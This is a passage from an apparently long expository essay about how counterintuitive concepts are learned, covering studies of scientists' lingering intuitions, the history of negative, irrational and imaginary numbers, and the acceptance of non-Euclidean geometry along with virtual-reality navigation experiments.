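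Brain imaging adds less evidence than it seems to. The scanner tracks blood oxygen as a sign of which regions are working. When the physicists judged conflicting statements, Allaire-Duquette and colleagues saw more activity in frontal regions that people also use to hold back a habitual response. They suggest that the physicists were suppressing naive ideas, but caution that the activity doesn't prove this, because the same regions are active in other kinds of mental work. Harder questions might produce a similar pattern by demanding more attention and memory.

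The results also vary between studies. Dunbar, Fugelsang and Stein (2007) showed people films of two falling balls of different sizes. Those who correctly judged that the balls should land together had more activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that helps detect errors and conflicts. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues expected to see the same in their physicists, but found it only for the biology statements. They suggest that the physicists were surer of their answers in physics, but they would need a new experiment to test this.

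Many of the scientists in these studies were also judging statements outside their specialty. Shtulman and Young point out that a biologist who studies reactions inside cells may think about whether plants are alive no more often than anyone else, and that a string theorist has no special reason to think about moss. The science professors in Shtulman and Harrington's study judged statements on topics from optics to illness. This objection applies less to the study of the 25 physicists, who were slower and less accurate on conflicting statements within physics. Still, probably few of them had spent their careers on school-level questions.

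### Whether experts gain new intuitions

An old intuition can survive while a new one develops alongside it. Allaire-Duquette and colleagues write that as expertise grows, the naive idea may weaken, the expert may get better at suppressing it, or the expert may develop a scientific intuition. They could not distinguish between these three possibilities with their experiment.

Some evidence from mathematics suggests that experts do more than suppress old intuitions. People who have just resisted a misleading rule, such as adding whenever a problem contains the word "more", are slower if the next problem calls for that rule. Lanoë and colleagues found that expert mathematicians also slow down, but less than other people, apparently because they have less to suppress. Potvin and Cyr (2017) found that science teachers were faster and more accurate than schoolchildren at judging which objects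 would float, although adults are faster than children at most tasks.

Whether scientists respond faster than other adults is less clear. Shtulman and Young say they do, but one of the two studies they cite, by Allaire-Duquette and colleagues, included only physicists. According to Shtulman and Lombrozo, the professors in Shtulman and Harrington's study were more accurate than undergraduates on conflicting statements but no faster. The professors were presumably older, and reactions slow with age, so training may still have sped them up somewhat.

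The findings on students are mixed as well. In Shtulman and Legare's experiment, students who had taken more science and mathematics courses answered conflicting statements a little faster, but were no faster on the others. Bonar reports that in the 2012 study, students with more expertise in a subject took longer to answer its conflicting statements.

The undergraduates in Shtulman and Young's second experiment took an average of 1.06 seconds to correctly judge a statement on which science and intuition conflict, and 0.94 seconds to judge other statements. Those times include reading the statement, so they leave little time for deliberate reasoning. The students had known for years that air and clouds have weight, and they could give the scientific answer almost as fast as an intuitive one. So people can probably learn to give quick answers that contradict their intuitive theories, but those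 answers remain slightly slower and less reliable than answers the theories support.

These experiments test intuition, the third grade of grasp. They provide little evidence about understanding, because a true-or-false question can't distinguish someone who can explain why air has weight from someone who has memorised that it does. A physicist who answers half a second late may understand the matter perfectly well, and the delay doesn't matter if she has time to check her work. But if she must act on her first impulse, an old intuition may still mislead her despite long training.

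All of this applies to concepts that contradict a theory people formed in childhood. Children don't form intuitive theories of chess openings or protein shapes, so people might learn an AI model's concepts in those fields more easily. An expert's trained habits could still compete with the new concepts.

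## Negative, irrational and imaginary numbers: extending a concept by its rules

Children first understand numbers through counting, as how many things there are and later, once they learn fractions, as how much of something there is. This idea doesn't allow for a length that no fraction can express, a quantity below zero or a number whose square is negative. Mathematicians eventually accepted all three. Each time, they kept most of the rules for calculating with the old numbers but gave up the way of picturing numbers that had made those rules obvious.

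### Irrational numbers

The diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 has length √2, by Pythagoras' theorem. Greek mathematicians discovered that no fraction equals this length. The usual proof assumes that such a fraction exists and derives a contradiction.

1. Suppose √2 = p/q, where p and q are whole numbers and the fraction is in lowest terms, so that p and q are not both even.
2. Squaring gives p² = 2q², so p² is even. Odd numbers have odd squares, so p is even too.
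3. Write p as 2r. Then 4r² = 2q², so q² = 2r², and q is also even.
4. Now p and q are both even, which contradicts step 1.

The result was awkward because the Greeks compared lengths by counting units. Two sticks are in the ratio 3 to 2 if some unit fits exactly three times into the first and twice into the second. The proof shows that no unit, however small, fits exactly into both the side and the diagonal of a square. Sfard (1991), in *On the Dual Nature of Mathematical Conceptions*, repeats the legend that the discoverer, Hippasus of Metapontum, ended up in the sea for his heresy.

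In the fourth century BCE, Eudoxus found a way to compare ratios without a common unit. On his definition, which survives in Book V of Euclid's *Elements*, *a* is to *b* as *c* is to *d* if the following holds for all positive whole numbers *m* and *n*:

- *ma* > *nb* exactly when *mc* > *nd*
- *ma* = *nb* exactly when *mc* = *nd*
- *ma* < *nb* exactly when *mc* < *nd*

For example, five diagonals of a square laid end to end are slightly longer than seven sides, and twelve diagonals are slightly shorter than seventeen sides. The ratio of diagonal to side therefore lies between 7/5 and 17/12. Every such comparison gives the same result in a small square as in a large one, so the ratio is the same in both, even though no fraction equals it. When two lengths are both whole multiples of some unit, the definition gives the same result as counting the units in each.

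Eudoxus had extended the concept of a ratio, but not the concept of a number. In antiquity, only the counting numbers were called numbers, according to *On the history of negative and complex numbers' interpretation* (Sinkevich, 2020). In 1872, Richard Dedekind used much the same idea as Eudoxus to define the irrational numbers. He defined each one by how it divides all fractions into those below it and those above it.

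### Minus times minus

Many people remember from school that a negative times a negative is positive, but not why. The reason is the distributive law, a × (b + c) = a × b + a × c. For positive numbers it describes a rectangle cut into two smaller ones. If it is to hold for negative numbers as well, then

0 = (−1) × 0 = (−1) × (1 + (−1)) = (−1) × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = −1 + (−1) × (−1)

and the last expression is zero only if (−1) × (−1) = 1.

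This argument shows that people must accept the rule that a negative times a negative is positive if they want to keep the distributive law. But it gives them no reason to keep the law, and nobody can check the answer by counting. The mathematician Mumford, in *What's so Baffling About Negative Numbers?*, could think of only two real situations that make the rule obvious. In one, a business that loses $10,000 a year runs out of money today, so a year ago, at time −1, it had (−1) × (−$10,000) = $10,000.

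In the 17th century the French theologian and mathematician Antoine Arnauld pointed out that negative numbers break another rule. The ratios −1/1 and 1/−1 both equal −1, so −1 is to 1 as 1 is to −1. But −1 is less than 1, so a smaller quantity is to a larger one as the larger is to the smaller, which never happens with positive numbers.

Arnauld was right that mathematicians had to give up a rule, because two rules that always agree for positive numbers conflict once negative numbers are included. They kept the rules of multiplication and division and gave up the rule about smaller and larger. Extending a concept by its rules therefore involves choosing which rules matter most, and people can reasonably disagree about the choice.

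Algebraists used the sign rule long before they accepted negative numbers, because it also applies to ordinary subtraction. For example, (8 − 3) × (7 − 2) = 56 − 16 − 21 + 6 = 25, which is correct only if the 6 is added. In a conference abstract in the Canadian Mathematical Society's *History of Mathematics from Medieval Islam to Renaissance Europe*, Christopher Baltus suggests that the rule was meant for such calculations. That would explain why algebra books well into the 17th century gave rules for negatives but rejected negative solutions. Gerolamo Cardano attacked even the rule in 1570, and according to *The alien realm of the minus* (1980), he was right that the standard proof was faulty.

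The doubts lasted longest in Britain. In *A dissertation on the use of the negative sign in algebra* (1758), Maseres set out to explain quadratic and cubic equations "without the Consideration of Negative Roots". In a passage quoted by the Swedish university KTH, he argued that a minus sign has no meaning in front of a single quantity when there is no other quantity to subtract it from. In *Principles of Algebra* (1796), the clergyman William Frend denied that negative numbers exist. As late as 1843, the mathematician Augustus De Morgan complained in an encyclopedia about their "obvious deficiency of rational explanation".

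According to Mumford, De Morgan reworked equations with negative solutions into statements about positive numbers. Suppose a mother is 40 and her daughter 22, and someone asks in how many years the mother will be twice as old as her daughter. The equation 40 + x = 2(22 + x) gives x = −4. A critic of negative numbers would say the question should have been how many years ago the mother was twice as old.

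These critics could calculate with negative numbers but objected that nobody could offer them more than a way to use them. Swetz, in *Mathematical Treasures*, credits the dispute over Frend's claim with helping to force a more careful study of the foundations of arithmetic.

### Bombelli's calculation

In his *Ars Magna* of 1545, Cardano asked how to divide 10 into two parts whose product is 40. No ordinary numbers work, because two that add up to 10 have a product of at most 25. Cardano's rule nevertheless gave the parts as 5 + √−15 and 5 − √−15, and he checked that they multiply to 25 − (−15) = 40. He called such roots sophistic, and he could dismiss them because the question had no sensible answer anyway.

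Cubic equations made them harder to dismiss. To solve an equation of the form x³ = px + q, write x as the sum of two unknowns, u + v. Multiplying out gives

(u + v)³ = 3uv(u + v) + u³ + v³

so x solves the equation if 3uv = p and u³ + v³ = q. For x³ = 15x + 4, this means that uv = 5 and u³ + v³ = 4. The two cubes must therefore add up to 4 and multiply to 125, which is as impossible for ordinary numbers as dividing 10 into parts with product 40. The same rule as before gives 2 ± √(4 − 125), or 2 ± √−121, and Cardano's formula becomes

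x = ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121)

Yet the equation has a perfectly ordinary solution, x = 4, since 64 = 60 + 4.

Rafael Bombelli, a hydraulic engineer, showed in his *Algebra* of 1572 how to get from the formula to the answer. In later notation, *i* stands for √−1, so √−121 is 11*i*. Bombelli calculated with such expressions by the ordinary rules, together with the rule that *i*² = −1:

(2 + *i*)³ = 8 + 12*i* + 6*i*² + *i*³ = 8 + 12*i* − 6 − *i* = 2 + 11*i*

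In the same way, (2 − *i*)³ = 2 − 11*i*. The two cube roots are therefore 2 + *i* and 2 − *i*, and when they are added the imaginary parts cancel:

x = (2 + *i*) + (2 − *i*) = 4

A review of *The natures of numbers in and around Bombelli's L'algebra* (2010) calls this the first recorded use of roots of negative numbers to find a real solution to a real problem.

Bombelli's calculation explains how the formula can be correct, but it is a poor way to find an unknown answer. It works because the cube root of 2 + 11*i* is simple enough to guess. To find the root without guessing, we can write it as *a* + *bi*, which gives *a*³ − 3*ab*² = 2 and *a*² + *b*² = 5. Eliminating *b* leaves 4*a*³ − 15*a* = 2, and substituting *x* = 2*a* turns this back into the original equation, *x*³ = 15*x* + 4.

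In 1843 Pierre Wantzel proved that no formula can solve some cubics without using imaginary numbers, even though all their solutions are real. If a cubic has whole or fractional coefficients and three real solutions, none of them a whole number or a fraction, then those solutions cannot be found using only ordinary arithmetic and real square roots, cube roots or higher roots.

### From useful symbols to accepted numbers

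René Descartes gave imaginary numbers their name in 1637, and added that no quantity corresponds to them. In 1685 John Wallis tried to find such a quantity. He explained negative numbers with the example of a man who walks five yards forward and eight yards back, and so has advanced −3 yards. For the square root of a negative number, he looked for a point outside the line the man walks along but in the same plane. According to Sinkevich, his contemporaries could not understand this.

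Mathematicians also didn't know whether calculating with imaginary numbers would keep producing new kinds of number. In 1702 Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who called imaginary roots an amphibian between being and non-being, concluded that the square root of √−1 was a different kind of imaginary number. But squaring (1 + *i*)/√2 gives *i*, which is √−1, so no new kind of number was needed.

Caspar Wessel, in 1797, and Jean-Robert Argand, in 1806, provided the picture that Wallis had been looking for. A *complex number* such as 3 + 2*i*, the sum of a real and an imaginary part, is the point three units to the right of zero and two units up. Multiplying by −1 turns a point halfway round zero. Multiplying by *i* twice has to do the same, so multiplying by *i* once is a quarter-turn. In this picture, *i*² = −1 means that two quarter-turns make a half-turn. For example, multiplying 3 + 2*i* by *i*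 gives −2 + 3*i*, and multiplying by *i* again gives −3 − 2*i*.

According to *From Euclid to Riemann and Beyond* (2019), Carl Friedrich Gauss already had a tangible image of complex numbers when he wrote his 1799 thesis, but avoided using them there. The electrical engineer Krasnok writes in *From False Roots to Phasors* (2026) that Gauss's 1831 discussion gave the geometric interpretation of these numbers broad authority.

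In the 1830s William Rowan Hamilton removed even the need for a picture. He treated a complex number as a pair of ordinary numbers, with a rule for multiplying pairs:

(a, b) × (c, d) = (ac − bd, ad + bc)

The pair (0, 1) represents *i*, and (0, 1) × (0, 1) = (−1, 0). Someone who accepts negative numbers will find nothing mysterious in this definition. If the arithmetic of pairs contained a contradiction, so would ordinary arithmetic.

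Accepting complex numbers, like accepting negative numbers, meant giving up an old rule. Real numbers can be put in order so that the square of every number except zero is positive. Complex numbers can't be ordered this way, because *i*² is −1. Someone who insists that every number must be larger or smaller than any other will never accept *i*, however well the calculations work.

### What the delay measures

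Nearly three centuries passed between Cardano's book and Gauss's discussion of 1831. Negative numbers caused more trouble in some places than in others, which suggests that such delays did not come only from the limits of human minds.

The *Nine Chapters on the Mathematical Art*, a Chinese collection of problems and methods that reached its final form around the first century CE, contains rules for adding and subtracting negatives. In one problem, someone who sells two cows and five sheep and buys thirteen pigs has 1,000 coins left over. Two more such trades give three equations:

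2C + 5S − 13P = 1000  
3C − 9S + 3P = 0  
−5C + 6S + 8P = −600

A cow costs 1,200 coins, a sheep 500 and a pig 300. The method adds and subtracts multiples of whole equations until only one unknown is left, which often produces negative numbers in the intermediate steps. People laid out the numbers with rods, and the commentator Liu Hui explained in 263 that red rods stood for gains and black ones for losses. In India in 628, 1,130 years before Maseres published his objections, Brahmagupta described positive numbers as fortunes and negative numbers as debts, and gave the rules for multiplying them.

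The Chinese method needed negative numbers, and coloured rods made them easy to handle. Standards of proof also differed. The *Nine Chapters* listed procedures without proving them, whereas British universities treated mathematics as a model of reasoning, so a rule that worked but had no justification was an embarrassment there. *From Euclid to Riemann and Beyond* suggests that the Chinese accepted negative numbers because they had the concepts of yin and yang, but this is a guess. Mumford argues that the West accepted negative numbers late because of special circumstances there, and that the delay was not inevitable.

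However, Chinese and Indian mathematicians may not have accepted quite the same thing that Maseres rejected. Krasnok warns that rods and debts formed a reliable system of calculation before anyone had a general theory of negative numbers. European merchants also handled debts every day while algebraists were calling negative solutions false. The comparison shows that people can learn to use negative numbers quickly when they need them, but it is weaker evidence that Chinese and Indian mathematicians understood them any sooner than Europeans did. There is no similar comparison for imaginary numbers, because no other tradition is known to have found them easy.

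The delay is also poor evidence of how long a learner needs once others have worked out the rules and pictures. American children now first encounter negative numbers at about age ten. People who study an AI model's concepts could be in the position of those children or of Bombelli, depending on how much of this work others have done for them.

### How a procedure becomes an object

Sfard (1995), in *The development of algebra*, doubts that the lack of logical foundations fully explains why people resisted these numbers. They may also have been unable to see a calculation as an object. Someone who thinks of numbers *operationally* reads 3 − 5 as an instruction to take five from three, which can't be carried out, while someone who thinks *structurally* sees it as an object, −2, with a place among other numbers.

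In her 1991 article, Sfard describes three stages by which learners move from the procedure to the object. In *interiorization*, they become skilled at a procedure on objects they already know, such as subtracting or taking square roots. In *condensation*, they learn to treat the whole procedure as a single step. A student at this stage can use 5 + 2*i* in a long calculation but regards it as shorthand. In *reification*, which Sfard thinks happens suddenly, the student sees 5 + 2*i* as a number in its own right. She thinks the number line and Argand's plane were decisive in the historical reification of numbers.

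She illustrates the benefit with an exercise. Students get the numbers from 1 to 25 and four operations (add 5, subtract 5, add 1 and subtract 1), with restrictions on their use, and have to combine them to get from 11 to 3. Then they see the same numbers on a grid with five rows of five, where the operations are steps south, north, east and west. Now they can easily see the answer, which is two steps north and two east. Sfard reports that classes find the tasks much easier with the grid, though it adds no information. Because students see the grid second, some of the improvement may come from practice.

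Reification is difficult because it involves what Sfard calls a vicious circle. Students have little reason to treat −2 as an object until they do things to it, such as multiplying it by −3, but multiplying it makes little sense until they see it as an object. So they have to calculate with negative numbers for a while without quite knowing what they are. Sfard quotes the logician Philip Jourdain on how mathematicians treated doubts about the new numbers: "Go on; faith will come to you".

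Bombelli may have gone through this himself. According to La Nave, in *Bombelli and L'Algebra*, he did not believe that the roots arising from cubics like x³ = 15x + 4 were numbers when he wrote a manuscript in 1550, but he did in his 1572 book. Other people never come to accept new kinds of numbers, or accept only some of them. Sfard cites a 1980 study in which half of 13-year-olds could not write 7 divided by 4 as a fraction. Jourdain, who died in 1919, still described a negative number as an order to subtract.

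Sfard admits that her scheme is speculative and that the order of the stages follows partly from how she defines them, so the history isn't an independent test of it. Geometry may be an exception, since people can see that something is round before they know how to draw a circle. But her account fits Carey's view that learners often use symbols before they understand them. For Sfard, reification brings that understanding, because it lets people know why a rule works as well as what to do.

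### Negative numbers in the mind today

To study how people represent numbers, psychologists time simple decisions. People are quicker to say which of two numbers is larger when the numbers are further apart, so they choose between 2 and 9 faster than between 8 and 9. *The mental representation of integers* (Mende, Shaki and Fischer, 2018) explains that this *distance effect* and similar findings point to a mental number line, with smaller numbers on the left.

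Adults show the same effect when both numbers are negative, according to the research reviewed in *Understanding less than nothing*. This could mean negative numbers have their own places on the mental line, but someone would also show the effect if they ignored the minus signs, compared 2 with 9 and then reversed the answer.

Pairs with one negative and one positive number are more informative. Varma and Schwartz, whose experiments Mende and colleagues discuss, found that adults compared −1 and 2 faster than −1 and 7, the opposite of the usual effect. Children did not show this pattern, and seemed to apply the rule that a positive number is greater than a negative one. Varma and Schwartz concluded that people start with rules, and that experience later reshapes their sense of magnitude so that negative numbers mirror the positive ones. This is close to what Sfard would predict, although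 comparing children with adults can't show what changed in any one person.

Brain scans fit the idea that adults process negative numbers as quantities. In an experiment by Gullick, Wolford and Temple, comparing negative numbers produced more activity in parietal regions that process number than comparing positive ones did, and the activity varied with the distance between the numbers. But the extra activity may only mean that negative numbers are harder. All these tasks test only the ordering of numbers, so an adult who sees at a glance that −2 is larger than −9 may still know that their product is 18 only from a rule.

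## Non-Euclidean geometry: giving old words a new meaning

Bombelli had a good reason to tolerate imaginary numbers, because they led him to correct answers to ordinary problems. The mathematicians who first worked out a non-Euclidean geometry had no such reason to accept it, and its theorems contradict what we see when we draw straight lines. Some of them proved these theorems correctly but believed the theorems were false. Most mathematicians accepted the new geometry only after they had found another meaning for "line" that makes its strange statements plainly true.

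### Saccheri's correct theorems

Euclid based his geometry on five postulates, which he asked readers to accept without proof. The first four are simple. One, for instance, is that a straight line can join any two points. The fifth, the *parallel postulate*, amounts to saying that through a point not on a given line, there is exactly one line in the same plane that never meets the given line.

Euclid's parallel postulate seems true, but nobody can check it by drawing, because two lines that look parallel might still meet a million kilometres away. For about two thousand years, mathematicians tried to prove it from the other postulates. Many of their proofs relied on an unstated assumption equivalent to the postulate itself, such as that the angles of a triangle add up to 180°, or that a figure can be enlarged without changing its shape.

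In 1733 the Jesuit priest Giovanni Girolamo Saccheri tried to prove Euclid's parallel postulate by contradiction. He drew a base, put up two equal sides at right angles to it and joined their tops. The two angles at the top must be equal, so they are both right, both obtuse or both acute. If they are right angles, the postulate follows. Saccheri ruled out obtuse angles by assuming that lines can go on for ever. He then supposed that the angles were acute and searched for a contradiction.

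Saccheri proved one theorem after another from the acute case without finding a contradiction. In this geometry, for example, the angles of every triangle add up to less than 180°, and some lines approach each other forever without meeting. Although he could work with it, he thought he had refuted it, and eventually rejected the acute case as "repugnant to the nature of the straight line". His argument treated two lines that approach each other in this way as if they met at an infinitely distant point and shared a perpendicular there, but neither line contains such a point.

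Johann Heinrich Lambert went further in a work he wrote in 1766, which was published after his death. He found that in the acute case a triangle's area is proportional to its *defect*, the amount by which its angles fall short of 180°. We can see why by cutting a triangle in two with a line from one corner to the opposite side. The cut adds two new angles, which together make 180°, so the defects of the two pieces add up to the defect of the whole triangle, just as their areas do.

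Lambert also noticed a link with imaginary numbers. On a sphere of radius R, a triangle with angles A, B and C, measured in radians (where π is 180°), has the area

R² × (A + B + C − π)

If R is the imaginary number *i*, then R² is −1 and the area becomes π − (A + B + C). Lambert remarked that the acute case might hold on some kind of imaginary sphere. He even wished it were true, because a triangle's angles would then fix its size, so there would be a natural unit of length and nobody would need a standard metre. But he still thought Euclid was right.

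### Discovery and neglect

Carl Friedrich Gauss was as cautious about geometry as he had been about complex numbers. In 1824 he wrote to Franz Taurinus that the acute case leads to a curious but thoroughly consistent geometry, and asked him to keep the letter private. Five years later he told the astronomer Friedrich Bessel that he feared the outcry if he published.

Nikolai Lobachevsky, a professor in Kazan, published the new geometry in Russian in 1829. János Bolyai, a Hungarian army officer, published his own version in 1832 as an appendix to a textbook by his father, who had once begged him to leave parallels alone. Gauss told the father that he could not praise the work, because that would mean praising himself. János never published mathematics again.

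Few people read either work for the next thirty years, partly because both were published in obscure places and Gauss kept silent. Readers also had good reason to doubt the new geometry, because nobody had shown that it was free of contradictions, and the one Saccheri had looked for might still turn up. Interest grew in the 1860s, when Gauss's letters appeared in print and Jules Hoüel translated Lobachevsky and Bolyai into French. Albert Einstein later wrote in *Non-Euclidean Geometry* that it took about a century of difficult work to give up the belief that Euclid's postulates are evident.

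Part of the difficulty came from what people meant by "straight line" and had little to do with imagining space. Astronomers had long calculated with triangles on a sphere, whose angles add up to more than 180°. They did not think this refuted Euclid, because the sides of these triangles are arcs of circles, which nobody called straight lines.

### How a disk proves the geometry safe

In 1868 Eugenio Beltrami interpreted the new geometry as the geometry of a saddle-shaped surface, on which a "line" is the path of a taut thread. Only pieces of this surface fit into ordinary space, so he also represented the whole plane inside a disk. Felix Klein developed one version of the disk in 1871 and gave the geometry its modern name, *hyperbolic*. Henri Poincaré used another version in the 1880s to solve problems about functions that seemed unrelated to parallels, which gave mathematicians who didn't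 care about Euclid's postulates a reason to learn the geometry.

A *model* of a geometry is a set of objects that make its axioms true when its words refer to them. In the Poincaré disk, the words have these meanings:

| Word | Meaning in the disk |
|---|---|
| Point | A point inside the disk, not on its edge |
| Line | A diameter, or an arc of a circle that meets the edge at right angles |
| Angle | The ordinary angle at which two such curves cross |
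| Length | Length measured with a ruler that shrinks towards the edge |

Suppose the disk has a radius of 1. A tiny ruler shrinks as it moves outwards, and its length at a distance *r* from the centre is proportional to 1 − *r*². A walker heading for the edge shrinks in the same way and never reaches it, because each step covers less of the drawing than the one before. The shortest route between two points usually bends towards the centre, where each step covers more of the drawing, so arcs serve as lines.

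Exactly one "line" passes through any two points of the disk, as Euclid requires, but the parallel postulate is false. Many different arcs pass through a point a little above a horizontal diameter and run to the edge without touching the diameter. If the point is one unit of length from the diameter, any line through it at more than about 40° to the perpendicular misses the diameter, whereas in Euclid's plane only a line at exactly 90° does.

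The disk also answers the worry about contradictions.

1. Suppose someone derives a contradiction from the axioms of hyperbolic geometry.
2. Replace "line", "length" and the other words throughout the proof with their meanings in the disk.
3. Each axiom is now a theorem of Euclid's geometry about circles, and each step of the proof is still valid, because its logic does not depend on what "line" means.
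4. The proof has therefore produced a contradiction in Euclid's geometry.

So hyperbolic geometry is consistent if Euclid's is. Mathematicians call this *relative consistency*, and Hamilton's pairs of numbers provide the same guarantee for *i*. The result for hyperbolic geometry also means nobody can prove the parallel postulate from Euclid's other axioms unless those axioms contradict one another.

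The disk is a less helpful precedent for learning concepts from AI models than it may appear. Fodor could have pointed out that the disk defines the new "line" entirely in Euclid's terms, so anyone who knew about circles could already express the new concept. Bolyai and Lobachevsky are better examples because they explored the geometry without knowing of any such translation.

### Two calculations

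Lambert's rule is exact if we choose the unit of length that makes the formulas simplest:

area of a triangle = π − (A + B + C)

A hyperbolic triangle with three 45° angles has an angle sum of 3π/4, so its area is π/4, or about 0.79. Its sides are each about 1.53 long, and a flat triangle with the same sides has an area of about 1.01. The difference grows with size. A flat triangle with sides of 100 has an area of about 4,330, but no hyperbolic triangle has an area above π, or about 3.14, however long its sides are.

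Circles are larger than in the flat plane. The formula for the circumference of a circle of radius *d* is

2π sinh *d*, where sinh *d* = (e^*d* − e^−*d*)/2

In the hyperbolic plane, a circle of radius 5 has a circumference of 2π sinh 5, or about 466. In the flat plane, its circumference is 2π × 5, or about 31.4.

We can check this in the disk. A point at hyperbolic distance 5 from the centre lies about 0.9866 of the way to the edge of the drawing. The circle through it measures 2π × 0.9866, or about 6.2, with an ordinary ruler. We convert ordinary length to hyperbolic length by multiplying by 2/(1 − *r*²), which is about 75.2 here, and 6.2 × 75.2 is again about 466.

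When a circle in the hyperbolic plane is large, each extra unit of radius makes its circumference about 2.7 times longer. Someone who understands this can predict without calculating that a walker who sets out for a distant house at slightly the wrong angle will miss it by a long way. Very small circles and triangles behave almost as they do in Euclid's geometry, so a person who saw only a small part of a hyperbolic world would have little reason to doubt Euclid.

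### Whether people can picture a curved world

Immanuel Kant argued in 1781 that space is the form in which the mind arranges everything it perceives outside itself, so we know the truths of geometry without learning them from experience. But he thought those truths could be denied without contradiction. For example, he held that the idea of two straight lines enclosing a figure is consistent, although nobody can construct such a figure in intuition. The consistency of hyperbolic geometry therefore doesn't refute him. A better objection would be that people can picture a hyperbolic world.

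The physicist and physiologist Hermann Helmholtz, in *The Origin and Meaning of Geometrical Axioms* (1876), argued that people can imagine a non-Euclidean world. He thought that imagining a world means imagining "the whole series of sensible impressions" that someone would have in it. He began with intelligent beings who live on a surface and perceive nothing outside it. On a sphere, they would find that any two "straightest" lines meet twice, and that larger triangles have larger angle sums. They could be as logical as we are and still adopt different axioms.

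Helmholtz then described what a visitor from our world would see in a three-dimensional hyperbolic space. The most distant objects would appear to be only some fixed distance away, perhaps a hundred feet. As she approached them, they would expand, more in depth than in height and width. Two lines that looked parallel from where she first stood would spread apart as she followed them. Certain lenses have a similar effect, but people who wear them soon judge distances correctly again, and Helmholtz expected the visitor to adapt just as quickly. He thought, however, that we cannot imagine a fourth dimension at all.

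Helmholtz also compared our world with its image in a convex mirror. As a man walks away from the mirror, his image shrinks, but so does the image of his ruler, so the man and his image count the same number of centimetres. Neither could convince the other that his own world was the undistorted one. He concluded that geometry describes how rigid bodies and light behave, and that people learn this by measuring.

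A follower of Kant can reply that Helmholtz has only described objects that swell and shrink in Euclidean space. Poincaré, in *Science and Hypothesis*, gave some support to both sides. He thought that beings with minds and senses like ours, but raised in a suitable world, might construct a different geometry, but that people who grew up here and were suddenly moved there could easily describe that world in Euclidean terms.

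In 1884 the logician Gottlob Frege accepted that people can reason about curved space without contradiction, but he denied that they can picture it. When they try, he wrote, they still use Euclidean intuition and call a line straight even though they see it as curved. This is exactly what people do with the Poincaré disk. Around 1900, in a manuscript he did not publish, Frege argued that only one of Euclidean and non-Euclidean geometry can be true, and that the other belongs with alchemy and astrology.

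Frege also objected to consistency proofs that change the meanings of words. He thought an axiom about lines states a truth about lines, so a theorem about arcs is about something else. He was right that the disk doesn't show how real straight lines behave. But the consistency proof depends only on the logical relations between the axioms, which stay the same when "line" refers to an arc. His claim that physics has no place for other geometries became harder to defend after 1915, when Einstein's general theory of relativity described gravity as the curvature of spacetime.

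Frege's claim about intuition is partly psychological. If people with enough practice could find their way in a curved space without translating it into a flat one, he would be wrong.

### What untrained people expect of lines

Izard, Pica and colleagues (2011), in *Flexible intuitions of Euclidean geometry in an Amazonian indigene group*, questioned indigenous Mundurucu people in the Brazilian Amazon who had no schooling in geometry. Physics Today's *Geometry skills are innate, according to study* (2011) reports that 22 adults and eight children took part. In one test they answered questions about lines, and in another they saw two corners of a triangle and estimated the position and angle of the third.

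They estimated a triangle's angles on a surface that the researchers described as perfectly flat, and their estimates added up to about 180°. They also said that a line has exactly one parallel through a given point. Their answers were about as accurate as those of French and American participants, except that American children aged five to seven did less well.

*Geometric minds skip school* (Science News) reports that Izard's group sympathises with Kant. But the experiment can't rule out Helmholtz's view, since the Mundurucu have spent their lives among rigid objects on ground that is nearly flat over short distances. Medical Xpress (2011) notes that the intuitions could be innate but slow to mature, or people could learn them by moving around. Either way, the Mundurucu intuitively accepted Euclid's parallel postulate before anyone taught it to them, so hyperbolic geometry contradicts something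 that people believe without schooling.

### Walking through impossible spaces

People notice little when a space breaks Euclid's rules. In *Wormholes in virtual space* (2017), Warren, Rothman and colleagues had participants wear virtual-reality headsets and walk through a simulated hedge maze. For some, the maze contained two invisible "wormholes" that moved them six or ten metres across the maze and turned them by 90° without a visible jump.

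These participants learned where things were about as quickly as others did in an ordinary maze. The hedges then vanished, and the participants had to walk straight from one remembered object to another. Their direction was off by 37° on average, towards where the route through the wormhole suggested the object was, compared with 4° in the ordinary maze. The direction they walked from the well to the cactus was far from the opposite of the direction they walked from the cactus to the well, although the two would be opposite on any consistent map. Only one of the 31 people who walked through wormholes in the two experiments reported anything odd.

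Warren and colleagues concluded that people remember their surroundings as a network of places, with rough distances and angles that need not fit together, rather than as a map. *Metric information in cognitive maps* proposes that people instead have a flat map that is systematically distorted, which would also explain the data. The maze was an ordinary flat space apart from its wormholes, so walking through it gives no practice with curvature.

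McAvan and McNamara (2026), in *Mental Representations of Impossible Non-Euclidean Environments*, found a stronger bias towards flat space. They put 32 people in two virtual rooms that overlapped by a metre, so that together the rooms were wider than the building around them. No one remarked on this. When these people later arranged the objects on a map, they drew the two rooms side by side and narrowed them to fit. Their pointing errors averaged 45°, compared with 17° for people who had seen normal rooms.

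On a curved surface, people also behave as if the ground were flat. Someone who walks from the North Pole to the equator, turns right and walks the same distance along the equator must turn another 90° to head home. On a flat field, the turn would be 135°. In *Cognitive Maps for a Non-Euclidean Environment*, Kim and Doeller (2024) gave 20 adults tasks of this kind on a small virtual planet that the participants had already spent a long time exploring. The participants' turns fitted flat geometry far better than spherical geometry. Nine of them knew that the angles of a triangle on a sphere don't add up to 180°, but their bias was just as strong as that of the rest.

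The participants still found hidden animals on the planet much more accurately than by guessing, even at long distances. Kim and Doeller suggest that the participants joined several small flat maps together. A flat intuition works fairly well on a curved surface when used this way, much as a flat city map works on the round Earth.

This doesn't refute Helmholtz's prediction that visitors would soon adapt. He was thinking of people who see their mistakes and correct them, whereas Kim and Doeller deliberately hid the correct route home after each triangle. The participants also spent only hours on the planet.

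### Practice in hyperbolic space

With virtual reality, people can test Helmholtz's thought experiment. *Non-euclidean virtual reality II* (2017) presents a simulation in which the floor plan is hyperbolic and the vertical direction is ordinary, so that people can walk around in it. Its designers hoped direct experience would give people a better "feel" for such spaces.

However, people judge depth from the slight difference between what each eye sees, which misleads them in hyperbolic space, where the floor seems to fall away. According to *Illustrations of non-Euclidean geometry in virtual reality* (2020), designers can avoid this problem by showing users a Euclidean model of the space, but users then see the geometry from outside, as Frege would have expected. It was still unknown whether people could learn to find their way with the altered depth perception.

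*Human navigation in curved spaces* (Widdowson and Wang, 2022) asked people to walk two sides of a triangle in flat, spherical and hyperbolic worlds, then point back to the start. Even in the curved worlds, they pointed roughly as if the space were flat. Kim and Doeller object that light followed curved paths in these worlds and there were no landmarks, so people could hardly have known that anything was unusual. Small trials suggest that people can learn to get around a confined hyperbolic space and notice some of its properties, such as how paths spread apart, but these abilities fall far short of a reliable sense of direction.

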